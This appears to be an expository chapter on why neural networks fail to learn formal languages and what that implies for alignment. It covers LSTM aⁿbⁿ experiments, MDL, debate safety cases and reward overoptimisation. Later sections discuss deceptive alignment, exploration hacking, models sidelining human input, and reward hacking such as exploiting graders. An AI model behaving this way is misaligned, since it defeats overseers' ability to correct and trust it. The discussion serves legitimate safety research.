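In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) applied several of these tests to aⁿbⁿ. They set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that one memory cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. The network predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero, and it gives the correct probabilities for every n.

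They then trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings, including five seeds, four amounts of data and several standard ways of preventing overfitting. The longest training string had n = 21. The validation strings, which they used to decide when to stop training and which network to choose, went up to n = 71. The network with the lowest validation loss was correct up to n = 72, just beyond the validation strings, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. On strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3 per cent of the predictable symbols right.

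The losses don't support the natural explanation that the search failed. The lowest training loss near the hand-built network was 0.358, the same as near the best trained network. More training lowered the loss to 0.357 near the best network trained without early stopping or a penalty on its weights, but it made the result worse, and that network got only 65.0 per cent of the predictable symbols right.

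The reason is that a sample of 1,000 strings does not match the true probabilities exactly. Only about five of those strings will have 15 or more a's. Suppose all five happen to continue with another a. The hand-built network correctly gives that a probability of 0.7, so its loss on that prediction is 0.36 nats per string. A network that gives it a probability of 1 has zero loss there, so its training loss is lower, but its loss becomes infinite as soon as a new string stops at that point.

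Lan and colleagues conclude that the objective is at fault and that neither a better search nor more data would fix it. They are right about the loss on the sample, which the hand-built network does not minimise. But it does minimise the population loss, because no predictor can beat the true probabilities. In the terms used for the other cases, the plain loss fails here through estimation error.

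In practice, more data would help very little with long strings. Only about 1 string in 200 billion has an n of 73 or more, so a network that fails on all of them has almost the same population loss as one that is always right. The distribution does specify the rule, but only through strings too rare for developers to collect.

The objective is at fault when it includes a penalty on the weights. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 and more to keep its count from drifting. An L2 penalty adds λ times the square of each weight, so at λ = 0.1 a single weight of 127 adds 1,613 to a loss of about 0.4. The lowest total near the hand-built network was 37,200, compared with 42.3 near the best trained one. Any search that minimised this total would reject the correct solution, so this is a specification failure. However, these penalties are very strong, and a weaker one would distort the objective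 less. Lan and colleagues examined only a small slice of the possible weights around each network, so they could not rule out a correct network with small weights elsewhere.

### Starting from the right answer

Abudy and colleagues ran the starting-point test on three languages. They began with a network that was correct or nearly so and trained it for 1,000 passes with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The figures show how far the loss on the test strings was above the best possible, in per cent:

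| Language | Starting network | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

An L1 penalty is proportional to the size of each weight instead of its square. Both penalties moved the networks away from the starting solution. Without a penalty, the networks barely got worse while their training loss fell slightly, which fits mild overfitting. The team used one seed, so changes this small are weak evidence.

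In a test on a toy fragment of English, a genetic algorithm started with a correct network among its candidates and used no penalty. It still ended with a network whose loss was 4.0 per cent below the true optimum on the training data and 39.4 per cent above it on the test strings. The algorithm uses no gradients, so a defect of gradient descent cannot explain the failure.

Both groups propose a different objective, minimum description length (MDL), which is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data with the network's help. A weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits in their code, while 1117/50,000 takes 57, so a very precise weight improves the score only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the network. The hand-built LSTM scored 3,920 on this objective and the best trained network 5,880. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural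 Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues had already used MDL to train networks for aⁿbⁿ and several harder languages, and proved many of the results correct for inputs of any length.

The code's length changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The groups use genetic search instead, which is much slower and has so far been limited to small networks.

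MDL can also discard a correct solution. In Abudy and colleagues' experiment on strings with two kinds of bracket, the search replaced a correct network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits. The smaller network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so it scored better under the objective, but its loss on the test strings was 2.0 per cent above the optimum. As with the free-energy formula, MDL can therefore favour a simpler rule until the developer has collected enough data.

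## What failures of learning mean for alignment

In alignment training, a model has to learn something much less tidy than a formal language. Developers want the model to be helpful and honest and to avoid harm, with many exceptions and borderline cases. They convey most of this through example answers, ratings and written principles. Even if that material specified the right behaviour completely, the model could still fail to learn part of it.

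### From complex values to a simpler approximation

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their alignment argument on this possibility. Some of its steps have much better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers align models mainly by choosing training data, which shape a model's internal workings only indirectly | A description of current methods |
| The intended values involve many special rules and edge cases, while a simpler heuristic complies on most training inputs | Plausible, but not measured in large models |
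| While data are limited, a Bayesian learner can prefer the simpler solution despite its higher loss | Proved, under technical conditions |
| SGD has a similar preference | A hypothesis, with some support from small transformers and a gridworld agent |
| Training could take a large model to a simplification of its developer's values and leave it there | Conjecture |
| The simplification would be dangerous | Conjecture |

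A model may need far more data to learn exceptions one by one than to learn a single principle that covers them all. Suppose it should comply with every request except in 1,000 kinds of situation, which together make up 1 per cent of requests. If each exception adds 10 to the local learning coefficient (LLC), learning all of them adds 10,000 and lowers the loss by 0.056 nats. By the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner would ignore the exceptions until it had seen about 2.6 million examples. If a single principle covered all the exceptions and added only 100 to the LLC, the learner would adopt it after about 17,000 examples.

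A large model may already have learned many such principles during pretraining, which would make the second case more realistic. The numbers are useful only for comparison, because researchers dispute how accurate the formula is for real networks.

The evidence about SGD is also less worrying than the conclusion. In the regression experiment, the simpler solution was the one that worked on new tasks, and in the gridworld, a typical run moved on to the best policy. Neither experiment involved anything like human values.

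Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a simplification might be dangerous because of patterns that are common in real data. Some subgoals, such as gaining power, help with so many aims that a model may learn them very firmly. A highly capable model might also learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and begin to sideline their input without openly contradicting them. The paper adds that the problem could get worse when developers compress a finished model to run it on phones or robots, as they often do, because compression trades some performance for lower complexity.

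### Safety arguments that need convergence

Some proposals for aligning very capable systems rely on proofs about the best possible play in a game. In debate, one such proposal, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge decides who is right, and reinforcement learning rewards the debaters accordingly. Its proponents hope that people can judge debates about questions they could not answer themselves.

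Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it rests on four claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
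- At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

At a global equilibrium, neither debater could raise its expected reward by switching to any other policy. At a local equilibrium, neither could raise it by making a small change, although a very different policy might. A proof about the global equilibrium does not apply if training stops at an equilibrium that is only local.

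Whether an agent is safe could depend on its error rate. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in one session and would need 50 bad ones to sabotage a research project. It would take about 10 bad actions at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 200 at 2 per cent.

Buhl and colleagues split the first claim into three parts. First, someone has to prove that a global equilibrium with efficient debaters exists. The developer then has to show that training has reached a local equilibrium, for example with evidence that further training brings little improvement and the outputs look reasonable. Finally, the developer has to show that this local equilibrium is close to a global one.

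The last part has the least support. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that algorithms can quickly solve certain games small enough to write out as a table. They offer this as weak evidence that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, but debate between language models is not such a game. They also say they have no good evidence that SGD won't get stuck in a local minimum.

They guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a well-rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. But a debater can also miss a strategy unintentionally. Suppose one debater, Alice, answers 2 per cent of questions wrongly, and the other, Bob, could expose every error with the same objection. If Bob raises it at only 1 in 10,000 opportunities, he will use it about twice in a million debates. Both debaters' rewards could appear to have plateaued,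 even though Bob could win up to another 2 per cent of debates by always raising the objection.

### What a convergence test would have to show

A flat reward curve would therefore not be enough to show that training has converged. An adequate test would have to put an upper limit on how much each debater could gain by switching to any other policy, including policies it never tries. Finding a better policy proves that training has not converged, but failing to find one is weak evidence of convergence unless the search was thorough.

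Buhl and colleagues propose one test that keeps Alice's policy fixed and trains Bob further against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she was not holding back. But Bob's extra training could miss the same objection for the same reason. A developer could strengthen the test by repeating it with other seeds and optimisers, or by giving Bob objections written by people or other models.

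Another proposal is to sample many answers from a trusted model and measure how much the best of them improves the reward, which gives a rough idea of what more exploration could achieve. Buhl and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to predict the returns to exploration. None of these methods yet provides the guarantee that the safety case needs, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap.

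One advantage of tests for forgone reward is that they don't require a developer to find out whether a model is scheming. Forgone reward is evidence that training has not converged, whether the model avoided it on purpose or by accident.

AISI lists two related open problems. The first is whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum. The second is whether anyone can derive a learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. Such a learning rate would be hard to derive even for a single network, because the learning rate also limits how sharp a solution can be before training becomes unstable.

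### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made the idea prominent. If a deceptive model and an aligned one behave identically throughout training, their losses are equal, which makes this a case of underspecification. However, imperfect learning at an earlier stage may influence which of the two a model becomes.

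In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger asks how much the route taken in training affects the final model. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can end in very different models, depending on what each learned along the way. If it is low, they end at essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. He considers both possible, leans slightly towards low path dependence, and allows for cases in between.

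His argument for high path dependence starts with a model that has learned a rough stand-in for the intended goal, such as heading for the end of a game level instead of the coin. Perfecting the stand-in brings less and less reward, so training also improves the model's knowledge of the world, including the fact that it is being trained. If an update then turns the stand-in into a long-term goal, the model has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Its performance improves at once, because it now uses everything it knows about what the developer wants. From then on its real goal doesn't affect its score, so there is no gradient to correct it.

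For low path dependence, Hubinger compares how much information it takes to specify each kind of model. An aligned model has to contain the developer's goal, or a reliable way of looking it up, and either may be complicated. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out the rest by reasoning. That reasoning takes computation, so pressure for speed would favour the aligned model. Hubinger doubts that developers will apply much of that pressure, because he thinks it makes models generalise worse. He concludes that deception is the default outcome under both high and low path dependence.

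The evidence about path dependence is mixed. As evidence that it is high, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data but generalised very differently. The addition experiments, where runs from different seeds split into two groups, also fit this view. As evidence that it is low, he cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD reaches a given solution about as often as that solution appears among randomly sampled weights that perform well.

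He also cites grokking as support, because the network eventually learns an exact algorithm. But networks trained on modular addition can learn either of two methods, known as Clock and Pizza, which is evidence against his view if the two methods really differ. AISI still considers it an open question how much generalisation depends on random initial parameters.

The two views suggest different precautions. If path dependence is high, a developer can inspect a model early, before it could hide anything, and correct a bad stand-in for the intended goal. If it is low, later training may undo that correction, and the developer would have to change what training favours overall. Hubinger measures the size of that task in bits. If deceptive solutions were favoured by 10 bits, they would be about 1,000 times as probable as aligned ones. A developer who repeated training would then need about 1,000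 runs on average to get one aligned model, and would also need a way to recognise it.

One weakness of the simplicity argument is that a deceptive model, to imitate an aligned one, also needs an accurate description of what the developer wants and a way to find that description in its own knowledge. If an aligned model can use the same description, the difference in complexity could be small.

Both versions of the argument also assume that training is thorough enough for the model to fully understand the intended goal and perform perfectly. Real training often leaves rare requirements unlearned. A model with such gaps could still become deceptive, but it would be distinguishable from an aligned one because it would make some mistakes on the training distribution.

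In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton reaches the opposite conclusion from Hubinger. He assumes that developers will pretrain a model on large amounts of data and then use human feedback to teach it to follow directions within ethical limits. He argues that deceptive alignment requires four properties, including goal-directed behaviour. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of emerging, all four would emerge less than 1 per cent of the time. On Hubinger's account, they would not be independent, because training on demanding tasks encourages both planning and knowledge of the training process. The disagreement is therefore largely about which properties training produces together, and in what order.

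### Scale, data and testing

Developers can reduce many learning failures without a complete theory of training. With enough data, the free-energy formula favours the solution with the lowest loss. Better optimisers also help. Muon, for example, learned rare facts that Adam mostly missed. Larger models trained from different seeds also tended to agree more with each other. These trends suggest that future models will follow any particular exception more reliably.

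However, data for alignment may remain scarcer than data for general skills. Fine-tuning often uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and people can supply only a limited number of careful judgements. Better optimisation also does not solve the problem of underspecification.

Testing is a more direct defence. A learning failure raises the loss on the training distribution, so a large enough random sample from that distribution will reveal it. If an exception applies to 1 request in 10,000, a random sample of about 30,000 requests has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. A developer who knows about the exception can write 100 test cases instead.

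Testing can also reveal a problem made up of many small gaps. If a model ignores all 1,000 exceptions in the earlier example, it will make about 300 mistakes on 30,000 random requests. Those requests will include only about a quarter of the exceptions, but the developer will know that the error rate is roughly 1 per cent and can investigate further.

This works only if someone can recognise a wrong answer, a difficulty that debate is meant to address. The loss also weights mistakes by how often they occur, not by how much damage they do. If a model makes a certain kind of mistake once in a million uses, it would make about 1,000 of them in a billion uses, yet a test of 30,000 requests would have a 97 per cent chance of finding none.

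Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue against relying only on testing and practical experience. In their comparison, engineers built early steam engines by trial and error but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to higher pressures. This is a reason to study training in more depth, but it does not show how much theory safe AI will require.

### When stopping short is safer

If the reward is flawed, reaching its optimum may be worse than stopping early. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model only approximates what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that learned to write long, confident answers that scored well without being more helpful, or to repeat rare tokens because of quirks in the reward model.

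*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but its maximum is at the rare, bad one. A standard way to model partial optimisation is to multiply each starting probability by e^(β × reward) and rescale, where a larger β means stronger optimisation. This gives:

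| β | Probability of output 3 | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation mostly moves probability from output 2 to output 1. Further optimisation makes output 3 dominate, and the result is worse than no training.

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2023, with a fixed reward model standing in for human judges. True reward first rose roughly with √K and later fell, where K is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of human comparisons, M. In a simplified model where the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation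 σ, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4. Moving the policy further than 6.4 nats from the original can't raise this limit, and it risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful range by only about 2.3 nats.

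Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true judge. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. The highest true reward that these smaller models could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), as the theory predicts, although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, so they did not test the effect of training a policy on such a reward.

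*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, however, some proxy with far less information improves on present performance.

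True reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks every output correctly, so choosing the best of more samples never systematically lowers the true reward. The paper also reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can fall from the start, or fall first and then improve. If it would later improve, stopping early could leave a developer with a worse model than continuing.

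Incomplete optimisation also tends to miss whatever is rare or hard to find, whether that is a flaw in the reward or a legitimate requirement. The part missed is the bad output in the three-output example, but the fraud rule in the refund example. If a grader accepts programs that merely print the expected output, the model may find that trick before a real solution, so stopping early could preserve the trick. Buhl and colleagues therefore want guarantees of thorough exploration only alongside a reward that developers have good reason to trust, since with a bad reward more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes.
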